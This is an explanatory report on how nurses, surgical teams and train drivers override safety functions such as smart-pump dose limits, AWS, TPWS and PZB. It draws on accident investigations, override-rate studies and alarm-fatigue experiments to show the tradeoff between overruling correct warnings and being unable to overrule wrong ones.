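# Human override failures in medical devices and train protection, and what they teach about AI agents

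## What the safeguards do and who can overrule them

Infusion pumps, surgical robots and trains have safeguards, which are functions that warn about, block or stop actions outside set limits. People can bypass most of these safeguards. A nurse can dismiss a dose warning, a surgical team can put the robot aside and operate by hand, and a train driver can release the brakes after an automatic stop. An override is any act by which a person bypasses a safeguard, whether for one warning or altogether. Override authority means the rules and controls that determine who may override a safeguard, for how long and with whose consent.

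### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump pushes fluid into a patient, usually through a vein, at a rate that a nurse programs. Older pumps delivered whatever rate the nurse typed. A "smart" pump first compares the entry with a drug library, a list of drugs, concentrations and dose limits that the hospital loads into it. *Making Healthcare Safer III*, a review for the US government's healthcare research agency, cites a pharmacists' report that 72.9 percent of US hospitals used smart pumps in 2013, up from 44 percent in 2007 (Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman, 2020).

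A smart pump compares the programmed dose with the range stored for that drug in its library. Suppose a doctor orders 5 micrograms of a drug per kilogram of body weight per minute for a 70-kilogram patient, and the bag holds 1.6 milligrams per millilitre. The patient needs 21 milligrams an hour, so the pump must run at about 13 millilitres an hour. If the nurse types 50 instead of 5, the pump would run at about 131. A pump without a library cannot distinguish the wrong rate from the right one, because it can deliver both.

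If a dose is outside a soft limit, the pump shows a warning that the nurse may dismiss without changing the settings. A hard limit blocks the infusion until the nurse programs a different dose. Pumps also show clinical advisories, which are notes on how to give the drug. The hospital chooses the limits. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, advises hospital pharmacists to work out the high and low dose ranges with other departments and to consider hard limits for high-risk drugs. The nurse at the bedside cannot override a hard limit, which only whoever maintains the library can change.

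The library check compares the dose with a general range for the drug. Unless the hospital has linked its pumps to its prescribing system, the pump has no record of what the doctor ordered for the patient, so it gives no warning when a wrong dose falls within that range.

### Surgical robots

The surgical robots in common use do not operate on their own. The surgeon sits at a console, looks at a magnified picture from a camera inside the patient, and moves a pair of hand controls. A computer converts those hand movements into smaller movements of instruments held by mechanical arms at the operating table.

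The system's main safeguard is to monitor its own motors, sensors and connections and halt the arms when it detects a fault. The staff can clear some faults and carry on. Others require a restart, or require the team to withdraw the instruments and finish by conventional surgery. A halt protects the patient from an arm that moves wrongly, but it can happen while an instrument is gripping tissue or a vessel is bleeding.

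### Train protection

A fast train often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see ahead, so railways warn the driver with a caution signal before a stop signal. Train protection is equipment that automatically brakes a train if it passes a stop signal or runs too fast. Passing a stop signal without permission is called a signal passed at danger.

Britain runs two systems side by side. The older, the Automatic Warning System (AWS), dates from 1952. *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2016) describes how it works. Typically about 180 metres before a signal, the train crosses a permanent magnet and then an electromagnet that carries current only when the signal is green. If the train's receiver detects the second magnet within about a second of the first, a bell rings. If it does not, a horn sounds and the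 driver has between 2 and 2.7 seconds, depending on the train, to press a button. Pressing it in time silences the horn and shows a yellow-and-black disc on the desk as a reminder. Otherwise the brakes apply. The horn also sounds if the electromagnet loses power, so that fault errs towards caution.

AWS has a large gap, though, because it only checks whether the driver reacted to the horn. If the driver presses the button from habit and keeps going, AWS does nothing further to stop the train.

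The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which British operators fitted to trains from 2002, covers part of the gap. It uses pairs of radio transmitters, called loops, between the rails, which switch on when the signal is red. A pair at the signal acts as a train stop, braking any train that crosses it. At higher-risk signals, another pair further back acts as a speed trap. The first loop starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out, it is going too fast and the brakes apply. The speed threshold is the distance between the loops divided by the timer's duration. With a one-second timer, loops 20 metres apart would trigger the brakes on any train going faster than 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. TPWS doesn't check speed between the trap and the signal, so a train that crosses the trap slowly and then accelerates won't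 be braked until it reaches the train stop.

TPWS also does not have to cover every signal. According to the British regulator's *Train Protection Systems* (Office of Rail and Road, 2024), the law does not require a train stop where the only possible collision is one train running into the back of another on the same track.

Germany's equivalent is PZB (*Punktförmige Zugbeeinflussung*, or intermittent train protection), which dates from the early 1930s. Magnets beside the track act on a magnet on the train at one of three frequencies. According to Deine Bahn (2021), a German railway magazine, a 1000 hertz magnet checks that the driver is alert and starts a period of speed supervision, limited by time and distance, while a 2000 hertz magnet brakes the train at once. The 1000 hertz magnet is used where a stop signal is announced, and the 2000 hertz magnet at the stop signal itself. A 500 hertz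 magnet between them starts a stricter speed check. PZB therefore continues to supervise the train for some distance after each magnet, which a TPWS speed trap does not. *Aktualisierung 4 der Richtlinie 483.0101* (2025), from the rule book of DB InfraGO, the company that runs most of the German network, lists supervising a train that sets off again towards a signal at stop among PZB's tasks. Drivers still follow the lineside signals, and PZB intervenes only when they don't handle the train as the signals require.

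Full automatic train protection (ATP) supervises speed all the way. The equipment works out a safe speed from the distance to the next stop signal or speed restriction, compares it with the actual speed, and brakes if the train is over. On level track with steady braking, the highest speed from which a train can still stop in time is the square root of twice the braking rate times the remaining distance. At a braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared that allows about 135 kilometres an hour with a kilometre to go, and about 67 with 250 metres to go. (Real systems add margins for gradient and for delay in the brakes.)

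German lines use a continuous system called LZB above 160 kilometres an hour because the usual 1,000 metres between the warning signal and the main signal is too short for stopping at such speeds, according to Deutsche Bahn's *Zugbeeinflussungssysteme bei der Bahn* (2016). If LZB fails, PZB takes over. The European Train Control System (ETCS), which Germany and Britain are both introducing, works much like LZB. British Rail tried ATP on two routes out of London, but the industry did not consider it reasonably practicable to extend either scheme to the rest of the network, and developed TPWS as a cheaper alternative. British law now requires ATP wherever it is reasonably practicable and TPWS as the minimum elsewhere.

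### Four ways of overruling a safeguard

The mildest override is to dismiss one warning, which leaves the safeguard in force to act again next time. A nurse does this by confirming a dose beyond a soft limit, and a driver in effect does the same by pressing the AWS button without slowing down. British train drivers can also override a safeguard in advance, by suppressing the TPWS train stop for a signal that the signaller has given them permission to pass at danger. The legal definition of train protection allows for this, since it concerns trains that pass a stop signal "without authority".

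A second way is to restart after the safeguard has stopped the train. BahnPraxis B (2016), a German railway safety magazine, describes this as the point where the technology has done its part and people must do the rest. British rules require the driver to contact the signaller after an AWS or TPWS brake application, and German rules require the same after PZB has stopped a train. The equipment enforces little of this. The British control unit holds the brakes on for 59 seconds after the driver acknowledges the intervention, then releases them whether or not anyone has called the signaller. Driving on without that call is known as "reset and continue".

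Isolation goes further by disconnecting the safeguard, which also prevents every later intervention. On the British steam locomotive Tangmere, opening a valve behind the driver's seat stops AWS and TPWS from applying the brakes. The horn and displays keep working unless the crew also closes a second valve, so the train can still appear protected. PZB has an isolating switch too. Since December 2025, DB InfraGO has allowed drivers to use it for ordinary shunting only if they expect the shunting to last more than 30 minutes. On many infusion pumps, a nurse can get the same result by programming a rate without choosing a drug from the library, because the pump then has no dose limits to apply.

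The last way to overrule a safeguard is to stop the machine and take over by hand. A surgical team that withdraws the robot's instruments and continues with conventional surgery overrules the whole machine, including its safeguards. This works only if the instruments for manual surgery are in the room and someone present can use them. A train driver needs this option less because the driver is already in control.

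### Two opposite failures

People can overrule a safeguard that has acted correctly. The Eisenbahn-Unfalluntersuchungsstelle des Bundes reported such a case in *Zugkollision, 01.08.2014, Mannheim Hbf* (2015). At Mannheim in 2014, the train protection system PZB stopped a freight train that had passed a signal at danger. The driver released the brakes, set off again after 23 seconds and hit the side of a passenger train, injuring 38 people.

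People can also be unable to overrule a safeguard that is wrong. For example, a patient might need more of a drug than usual, but the nurse cannot start the infusion because the hospital set the hard limit too low.

Measures against one of these failures tend to make the other more likely, because operators and designers alike may be unsure whether an intervention is correct when it happens. Suppose a safeguard intervenes 100 times and is right 90 times. Without an override, all ten wrong interventions stand. With an override, operators might cancel nine of the ten wrong interventions but also, by mistake, nine of the 90 right ones. These numbers are invented, but any override that people use with imperfect judgement produces some tradeoff of this kind.

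The isolating valve on the locomotive Tangmere lets the crew keep the brakes off when the AWS equipment has a fault or the locomotive needs to be towed. A separate switch isolates TPWS alone, partly because pushing a coach in front can set off spurious braking. These are sensible provisions for when a safeguard is wrong. But near Wootton Bassett in 2015, the same valve cancelled a correct TPWS brake demand. Removing the valve would have prevented that cancellation, but it would also have left the locomotive stranded at the next fault.

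How strictly to limit overrides depends on how much harm an unnecessary stop would do. A stopped train is usually in a safe state, meaning it can be left that way without causing harm. An unnecessary stop therefore mostly causes delay, which is a good reason to make railway overrides hard to use. The argument is much weaker for a pump delivering a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, because the interruption may itself injure the patient. Better detection helps in both cases, since people have fewer reasons to overrule a safeguard that is seldom wrong.

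### What the evidence can show

Much of what is known about these failures comes from accident investigations and reports to regulators, which are useful but don't measure how often overrides go wrong.

An accident investigation reconstructs a single event, often to the second. The British and German rail investigators look for causes and expressly do not assign blame or liability. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch also grades its confidence, calling a factor "probable" when it is highly likely but slightly uncertain, and "possible" when there is some evidence but much more doubt. Even central facts can be uncertain. On Tangmere, the data recorder channel for the isolating valve was not working, so investigators had to infer the valve's use from other channels and the crew's accounts.

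A larger weakness is selection bias. Investigators arrive after something has gone wrong, so they seldom see the overrides that did no harm or prevented it. After Mannheim, the Eisenbahn-Unfalluntersuchungsstelle des Bundes learned that other drivers had released PZB braking and driven on without calling the signaller, and that no accident had followed. It did not report how many such cases there were, so the Mannheim collision alone is not enough to estimate how risky a single unauthorised restart is.

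Reports on medical devices are far more numerous. Hall and colleagues note that the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, and that manufacturers conducted 87 recalls in the same period. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow trends or compare devices. Many events go unreported, nobody has verified that the device caused each reported event, and the database doesn't show how often people use the devices. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals have reporting duties, while clinicians and patients may report if they wish. Even mandatory reporting depends on somebody noticing the event and connecting it with the device.

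Rates have to come from studies that count every use, including the uneventful ones. Lyons and colleagues, whose work Hall and colleagues review, did this for infusions at 16 English hospital trusts and found at least one procedural or documentation error in 47.9 percent of them. Even a valid error rate like this one may be a poor measure of harm, because the most common error was a failure to follow the hospital's labelling rules, and some staff had deliberately departed from procedure for the patient's benefit.

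## Overriding dose warnings on infusion pumps

Smart pumps log every entry, every warning and what the nurse did next, even when nothing went wrong. Researchers can therefore count millions of dismissed dose warnings, which is possible for few other kinds of override. The logs don't record the nurse's reasons or the patient's condition, so they are much better evidence of how often nurses override warnings than of how often they were right to.

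### Programming the pump

The nurse starts by choosing a care area, such as neonatal intensive care, because a hospital can set different limits for the same drug in different units. The nurse then picks the drug from the library. Many entries fix the concentration, but some leave it blank for the nurse to fill in. For drugs dosed by body weight, the nurse also enters the patient's weight. Finally, the nurse enters either the dose or the rate, and the pump calculates the other.

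Once the nurse confirms the entry, the pump checks it against the stored limits and starts the infusion if the dose is within them. After a soft-limit warning, the nurse can carry on without changing anything (an override), correct the dose or rate (reprogramming), or clear the entry and start again (cancelling). Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019) use these terms in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*. If the dose is beyond a hard limit, the pump forces the nurse to cancel.

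A nurse can still get past a hard limit by running the pump outside its drug library, according to *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals.

Hospitals don't give every drug a hard limit. In the unit that Melton and colleagues studied, 60 percent of the drugs and fluids in the library had a hard maximum. Some pumps also warn when the nurse changes a running infusion by more than a set percentage in one step. That warning depends only on the size of the change, so it can appear even when the new dose is ordinary.

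### A slipped decimal point

The Joint Commission lists decimal-point mistakes among the most common pump programming errors. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, tested how well dose limits would catch them in a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki. Staff there had reported three such errors in 2018 and 2019. In one, the pump ran noradrenaline at 0.3 millilitres an hour instead of the ordered 0.03.

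The researchers set most soft upper limits at 1.1 times the highest usual dose, which leaves room for rounding. For the painkiller fentanyl, the highest usual dose was 2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, so the soft limit was 2.2.

A premature baby who weighs 1 kilogram might need 0.5 micrograms of a drug per kilogram per hour, from a syringe that holds 5 micrograms per millilitre. The correct rate is 0.1 millilitres an hour, and the soft limit corresponds to 0.44. If the nurse types 1.0 instead of 0.1, the pump calculates a dose of 5 micrograms per kilogram per hour, more than twice the soft limit, and shows a warning. The nurse can then reread the order and correct the rate before the baby has received any of the drug. If the nurse overrides the warning, the baby gets 5 micrograms in the first hour instead of 0.5.

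The Helsinki unit used only soft limits because doctors in intensive care sometimes need to exceed the usual maximum. If it had added a hard limit of, say, 4 micrograms per kilogram per hour (an invented figure), or 0.8 millilitres an hour, the pump would have rejected the entry of 1.0 and the nurse would have had to enter a different rate. But it would also have rejected 5 micrograms if a doctor had ordered that dose on purpose. A mistaken entry of 0.6 millilitres an hour would still have produced only a warning that the nurse could dismiss.

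Both limits work only if the nurse has chosen the fentanyl entry. Suppose the nurse instead picked the entry for heparin flush, a weak solution that keeps a line from clotting. The unit's soft limit for heparin flush was 0.66 units an hour, or 1.1 millilitres an hour at 0.6 units per millilitre. The mistyped rate of 1.0 is just below that, so the pump would start a tenfold overdose of fentanyl without giving the nurse any warning to override.

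Kuitunen and colleagues programmed test pumps with four drugs for imaginary babies of 1 and 3.5 kilograms. All 32 tenfold errors set off a warning, as did 38 of the 64 twofold and fivefold errors. The other errors were missed because the starting doses were low. In one example, a baby could receive fentanyl at 0.4 millilitres an hour, four times the intended rate, without reaching the soft limit. The limits did worst when the researchers entered one drug's rate under another drug, catching only 24 of 98 errors.

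### How often nurses override

Melton and colleagues studied a 59-bed neonatal intensive care unit in Cincinnati. Nurses there started more than 370,000 continuous drug infusions between 2014 and 2016, and about 4 percent of the starts set off a warning. Nurses overrode 73.6 percent of the 15,720 warnings, cancelled after 23.3 percent and reprogrammed after 3.1 percent. They overrode 79 percent (8,075 of 10,168) of the warnings about doses above the soft maximum.

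Adult and mixed hospitals have reported both higher and lower rates. *The impact of drug error reduction software* (Sutherland, Gerrard and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study at a single English site, where staff overrode 66.3 percent of 3,700 warnings. *High-alert medication administration and intravenous smart pumps* (Marwitz, Giuliano and Su, 2019) found that clinicians at several hospitals overrode most warnings, whatever the type of pump. The same was true of high-alert drugs, which are the most likely to cause serious harm if someone makes a mistake with them.

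*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count and one of the newest. It pooled logs from 90 institutions, covering 13.7 million infusions between 2014 and 2020. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. They found 33.3 warnings for every 100 infusions that used the drug library. Users overrode 96.4 percent of warnings, excluding hard limits, which nobody can dismiss. An override meant that the user dismissed a soft-limit or rate-change warning and the infusion went ahead unaltered.

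That is far above the Cincinnati figure, but much of the gap comes from what each study counted. About 20 of the 33 warnings per 100 infusions were rate-change warnings, which users overrode 97.8 percent of the time. Nurses routinely trigger these warnings when they adjust a drug to a patient's response. For soft limits alone, the average override rate was 92.9 percent. The remaining difference could have many causes, one of which may be that a team in Cincinnati reviewed the library every month and updated it four or five times a year.

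Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, analysed 35,738 infusions from 2023 in five units of a hospital in Bogotá. They counted 9,995 overrides and 5,589 hard-limit blocks. They did not report how many soft warnings nurses heeded, so we cannot calculate an override rate to compare with the others. Hard-limit blocks were much more frequent at this hospital, at about 24 per 100 library infusions, against 2.5 in the logs that Souza and colleagues pooled.

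Some of the blocked doses in Bogotá were far above the hard limits. The limit for the sedative midazolam was 15 milligrams an hour, and someone tried to program 200. For noradrenaline the limit was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the highest attempt was 280. Entries like these were very probably mistakes. But there were also attempts to run fentanyl at 550 micrograms an hour against a limit of 500, which could well have been the dose the doctor wanted.

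### Justified and mistaken overrides

These override rates don't measure errors. A limit describes the usual range for a drug, and some patients need doses above it, so treating them requires overriding the warnings. In one month in Cincinnati, a single baby accounted for three quarters of the unit's warnings, including 412 about midazolam and 415 about the opioid hydromorphone. Melton and colleagues found that repeated warnings clustered around patients who needed much higher doses than normal, most often at the end of life, when doctors had greatly increased sedatives and painkillers.

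Other warnings concerned trivial amounts. Several drugs, including morphine, produced many warnings at doses only 20 percent above the soft limit. About a third of all warnings in the unit were for doses below the soft minimum, and Melton and colleagues considered these warnings unlikely to prevent much harm. Frequent warnings like these can also make nurses less responsive to the important ones.

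Researchers have tried several ways of separating justified overrides from mistaken ones. The easiest uses the pump's log. If nurses usually override warnings, one who cancels or reprograms the infusion instead has probably found a real mistake. Melton and colleagues counted 2,093 such corrections after soft-maximum warnings. But this method can't distinguish a nurse who makes a mistake and overrides the warning from one who knows what the patient needs. It also counts a false correction when a nurse cancels an infusion and restarts it outside the drug library.

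Reviewing events by hand is slower but reveals more. Melton and colleagues examined 20 of the unit's hard stops and judged that 15 were true discrepancies. In the other five, nurses had programmed two to four times the dose, probably so that the drug would reach the end of the tubing in 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour.

The best way to judge whether overrides were appropriate is to have clinicians compare each one with the patient's record. *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology* (Grissinger, 2015) cites a study that did this for drug interaction warnings that doctors had dismissed in prescribing software. Reviewers considered 68.2 percent of the overrides appropriate. But many of the doctors had justified the override by saying they would monitor the patient, and only 35.5 percent of those whose overrides passed review did so. An override that was sound at the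 time can therefore become a bad decision if the promised monitoring doesn't happen.

Souza and colleagues had no patient records to compare with their logs, so nobody knows what share of the 3.7 million overrides in their data were mistakes.

### Overdoses after a dismissed warning

*Smart Pump Custom Concentrations Without Hard "Low Concentration" Alerts* (2012), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit, describes a mistaken override. A doctor had ordered hydromorphone at 2.5 milligrams an hour, and the bag held 20 milligrams in 100 millilitres. That was not the hospital's standard concentration, so the nurse had to type it in and mistakenly entered 2.5 milligrams in 100 millilitres.

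The pump's concentration setting was now eight times too low, so to deliver 2.5 milligrams an hour it would have to run at 100 millilitres an hour instead of 12.5. The calculated dose matched the doctor's order, so a dose limit could not catch the error. The pump's soft limit for low concentrations did trigger a correct warning, but the nurse thought it unimportant and overrode it. The whole bag ran into the patient within an hour.

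ISMP did not learn what happened to this patient. In a second case, a nurse made the same kind of mistake with the diuretic furosemide and bypassed the same kind of warning. The patient received ten hours' worth of the drug in one hour but was not harmed. A third patient needed treatment for low blood pressure after a pump programmed with the wrong concentration delivered a bag of the heart drug milrinone within minutes instead of over eight hours. The account of this case doesn't mention a warning, so it is evidence of harm from a programming error but not from a dismissed warning.

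ISMP's explanation for the overrides is that nurses may confuse a "low concentration" warning with a "low dose" warning. A low dose sounds fairly safe, but a low concentration setting is dangerous because the pump runs faster to compensate. ISMP therefore advised hospitals to make the minimum concentration a hard limit, especially for high-alert drugs. Six years later it published another alert on the same hazard, *Smart pump custom concentrations without hard "low concentration" alerts can lead to patient harm* (2018).

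Grissinger describes a case from Pennsylvania's state reporting system in which a pharmacist and a nurse each bypassed a warning on an order for heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The pharmacist typed the patient's weight, 74 kilograms, into the dose field, so the order became 74 units per kilogram per hour instead of 13. The pharmacy software gave a dose warning, which the pharmacist overrode for reasons nobody established. The nurse then tried to load the order into the pump automatically, received another warning, and programmed the pump by hand. The patient received 5,476 units in an hour instead of 962. The published account does not give the patient's outcome.

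The heparin case was one of 583 override errors that Grissinger analysed from 2013 and 2014, after removing reports in which the override was clinically warranted or had not caused the error. Only two of the 583 harmed a patient. This count may understate the danger of mistaken pump overrides, because most of the reports concerned drug cabinets and staff report only what they notice. The low rate of harm is consistent with the furosemide case, in which a patient tolerated a large overdose.

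### Hard limits on vasopressors

If nurses sometimes dismiss correct warnings, hospitals can turn some soft limits into hard ones. *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues, 2017) measured what happened when five hospitals in one network added hard upper limits to their existing soft limits for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The study examined 65,680 pump entries from April 2013 to May 2014, 19,377 before the change and 46,303 after it.

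After the change, warnings fell from 4.7 to 4.0 percent of entries. The share of warnings that were effective, which the researchers treated as a measure of errors prevented, rose from 23.0 to 37.3 percent. Together, these figures imply that effective warnings rose from about 1.1 to 1.5 per 100 entries, while ineffective warnings fell from about 3.6 to 2.5.

The programmed doses also fell, from an average of 188 percent above the soft limit before the change to 95 percent above it afterwards. The spread was very wide (a standard deviation of 380 percentage points before and 128 after), so much of the difference probably came from a small number of extreme entries, which are the ones a hard limit is best at stopping.

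This is fairly good evidence that hard limits reduce large overdoses, but weaker evidence that they prevent errors in general. Nurses cannot dismiss a hard limit, so more warnings were bound to end in a changed entry, even when the original dose was correct. The study also compared two periods without a control group, so other changes in the hospitals over those fourteen months could have contributed.

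### Hard-limit events at two English trusts

In a study funded by the pump manufacturer BD, Sutherland and colleagues asked how much harm hard limits had prevented. They collected twelve months of pump logs from each of two NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England, between January 2016 and April 2017. After excluding chemotherapy, blood products and some other fluids, they had 745,170 infusions. Staff had used the dose-checking software for 338,263 of these, and in that group they tried to exceed a hard maximum 6,067 times, or 17.9 times per thousand infusions.

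In 4,652 of the attempts (77 percent), the dose was less than twice the hard maximum. The researchers looked at a sample of these, including all those involving insulin, and concluded that they were rounding, small discrepancies or appropriate increases in dose. One was a maintenance fluid at 185 millilitres an hour, when the hard limit was 150. So most of the hard stops at these trusts blocked doses that would probably have done no harm.

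Twelve pharmacists, in three groups of four, rated the remaining 1,415 events from 0 for no harm to 10 for probable death. They assumed that the pump had given no warning and that the infusion had run until the next scheduled check. On average they put 747 events in the category of little or no harm and 668 in the moderate or severe categories. Potassium chloride, which can stop the heart in overdose, accounted for 28.1 percent of the 668. The pharmacists judged that 110 events could have caused permanent disability or death.

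Sutherland and colleagues conclude that the software prevented severe harm or death in 110 patients, a stronger claim than their data support. The pharmacists knew only the drug, the clinical area, the dose and the limit. They could not tell whether the nurse would have noticed the mistake unaided, or whether several events came from repeated attempts on one patient.

Even so, 110 potentially severe events in 338,263 checked infusions is about one in 3,000, which is a lot for a large hospital. According to the pharmacists' ratings, hard limits stop a few very dangerous doses and a great many harmless ones. Nobody can distinguish the two from the log when the nurse presses the button.

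### Errors that dose checking cannot catch

Even well-chosen soft limits allow a wide range of doses, and ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, warns that a dose within that range can still be dangerously wrong for the patient. A pump that checks doses on its own also cannot detect whether it is connected to the right patient or whether the patient's condition has changed since the doctor wrote the order.

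HSSIB's *Procurement, usability and adoption of 'smart' infusion pumps* shows that the concentration matters just as much. HSSIB, which investigates safety failures in English healthcare, examined three fentanyl overdoses in November 2018, in three different critical care units at one trust. In each case, the pump was set to the wrong concentration when a doctor gave an extra dose through the drug library. All three patients received the whole syringe, and one got about 600 micrograms instead of 25. The dose check gave no warning because the dose it calculated was correct. Staff noticed quickly, and none of the patients suffered serious harm. The trust had planned to use a single fentanyl concentration in all three units, but dropped the idea after nurses pointed out that one unit used a different one.

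The wrong drug can be even harder to detect. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner investigated the death of a man in his nineties who was having seizures in hospital in 2018. His doctors had prescribed 500 milligrams of levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug. Two nurses took levomepromazine, an antipsychotic, from the same shelf, opened 20 ampoules to make up 500 milligrams, and started an infusion. The patient had received 210 milligrams by the time one of them stopped it, and he died three days later of pneumonia following the overdose. Dose limits would not have helped, because the nurses believed the bag held levetiracetam and would have selected that drug on the pump, for which 500 milligrams was the prescribed dose.

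The share of infusion errors that dose checking could prevent depends on which errors are counted. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the plan for a large English study, cites a survey of infusions throughout one hospital that used ordinary pumps. The surveyors found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs, and estimated that a smart pump working on its own would have prevented only one of these errors. A 2013 analysis by ECRI, which the Joint Commission cites, was more favourable, estimating that dose checking could have prevented 28 percent of infusion errors and that linking the pump to the patient's electronic record could have prevented 75 percent.

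A linked pump receives the drug, concentration and rate directly from the order, so a nurse cannot misplace a decimal point while copying them. But the pump also copies any mistake in the order. In the Pennsylvania heparin case, the error was already in the order when the nurse tried to load it, and the pump's warning was the last check before the drug reached the patient.

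## How false alarms teach operators to ignore warnings

Nurses override most dose warnings from infusion pumps, including some correct ones. A likely reason is alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after getting many that needed no action. Train drivers, pilots and control-room staff can develop it too.

Alarm fatigue has at least three causes. The first is volume, since a person can attend to only so many warnings in an hour, even if every one is correct. The second is low trust, which develops when most warnings are false. The third is habit, because someone who dismisses the same warning dozens of times a day may start doing it without thinking about what the warning means.

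These causes need different remedies. More accurate warnings can restore operators' trust, but they do little for a driver who presses the button by reflex. That driver needs equipment that checks more than whether the button was pressed. An overloaded nurse needs fewer warnings or more help, however accurate the warnings are.

### Why most warnings are false when danger is rare

How far an operator should trust a warning depends on its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that are correct. Three numbers determine it: the share of actions that are dangerous (p), the share of dangerous actions that set off a warning (h, the detection rate), and the share of safe actions that set one off (f, the false-alarm rate). Correct warnings occur in p·h of all actions and false warnings in (1 − p)·f, so

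PPV = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose nurses program 100,000 infusions, of which 100 have a dangerous dose (p = 0.001). The pumps detect 90 percent of the dangerous doses (h = 0.9) and give a false warning for 5 percent of the safe ones (f = 0.05). The nurses see 90 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones, so only about 1.8 percent of the warnings are correct. Most warnings are false, even with a false-alarm rate of only 5 percent, because there are 999 safe infusions for every dangerous one.

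Better detection hardly changes this. If the pumps detected all 100 dangerous doses, the PPV would rise only to about 2.0 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.4 percent (f = 0.004) would leave about 400 false warnings and raise the PPV to about 18 percent. The ratio of correct to false warnings makes the reason clear:

correct / false = p / (1 − p) × h / f

The detection rate is already 0.9, so improving it can raise this ratio by at most a ninth. The false-alarm rate can fall tenfold or more, but for half of the warnings to be correct, the pumps would have to give at most about one false warning per 1,100 safe infusions.

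Widening the dose limits is the easiest way to reduce false warnings, but it also makes the pumps miss more dangerous doses. Suppose wider limits lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.4 percent and the detection rate to 80 percent. The PPV would still be only about 17 percent, and the pumps would miss 20 dangerous doses instead of ten. Patients would be safer only if nurses heeded a larger share of the correct warnings, for example half of the 80 instead of a third of the 90.

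In practice, even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have low PPVs, as *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out. Sutherland and colleagues studied hard stops in which pumps blocked 6,067 doses. Pharmacists rated 668 of these moderate or severe. If only those 668 were dangerous, the PPV was roughly 11 percent, even though the pumps blocked only about 1.6 harmless doses per 100 checked infusions.

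### Experiments with unreliable alarms

Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly to alarms when at least 39 percent were correct, but much more slowly when only 25 percent were.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

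Matching, which means answering the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for an operator who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a share q of alarms is true and the operator answers a random share r, the operator is right in r·q + (1 − r)·(1 − q) of cases. When 25 percent of alarms are true, an operator who matches is right 62.5 percent of the time, while one who ignores every alarm is right 75 percent of the time.

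Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied a wider range of reliability in four experiments with 256 students. The students ran a simulated chemical plant, where they did mental arithmetic to order supplies and used an alarm to help check the quality of containers. The alarm always detected 80 percent of faulty containers and gave false alarms for 40 percent of good ones. The researchers changed only how often containers were faulty, so the alarm's positive predictive value (the share of its warnings that were correct) was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The students practised with the alarm first and then learned its exact error rates.

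In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. By the second round, the group whose alarms were true 10 percent of the time answered about 16 percent of them, while the groups at 70 and 90 percent answered nearly all. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly every one.

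The students who ignored nearly every alarm were sensible, at least when fewer than half of the alarms were true. They won two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, so they lost no more points for missing a fault than for responding to a false alarm. In a hospital or on a railway, missing a danger usually does far more harm than responding needlessly. At a PPV of 1.8 percent, it is worth responding to every warning if missing a danger is more than about 55 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. Rereading a drug order takes seconds, so a nurse should normally do it even when nearly all the warnings are false.

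### Letting people check the alarm

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check each alarm against an always accurate image of the container. A check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not work on the orders. The habit of ignoring alarms almost disappeared. Even in the group where 90 percent of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and they made the right decision after 98 percent of alarms.

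This extra care slowed the other work. In the three groups with PPVs of 50 percent or less, students completed an average of 60.5 orders, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment. When the researchers nearly doubled the time each check took, to about 14 seconds, 60 new students checked only slightly less often.

A heavier workload made more difference. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students did a third task at the same time. In the group where only 10 percent of alarms were genuine (a PPV of 10 percent), students again ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90 percent of them. At a PPV of 30 percent, checking was still the most common response.

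These results are good evidence that people ignore alarms less when they can check them easily and have time to. They are weaker evidence about nurses and drivers, who work with alarms for years. The students used this one for less than an hour and knew its exact reliability, which few operators know.

### Trusting silence too much

An operator can also rely too heavily on the absence of a warning. Human-factors researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and not acting when there is no alarm "reliance". Compliance depends mainly on the positive predictive value (PPV), while reliance depends on the negative predictive value, the share of silent cases that are safe.

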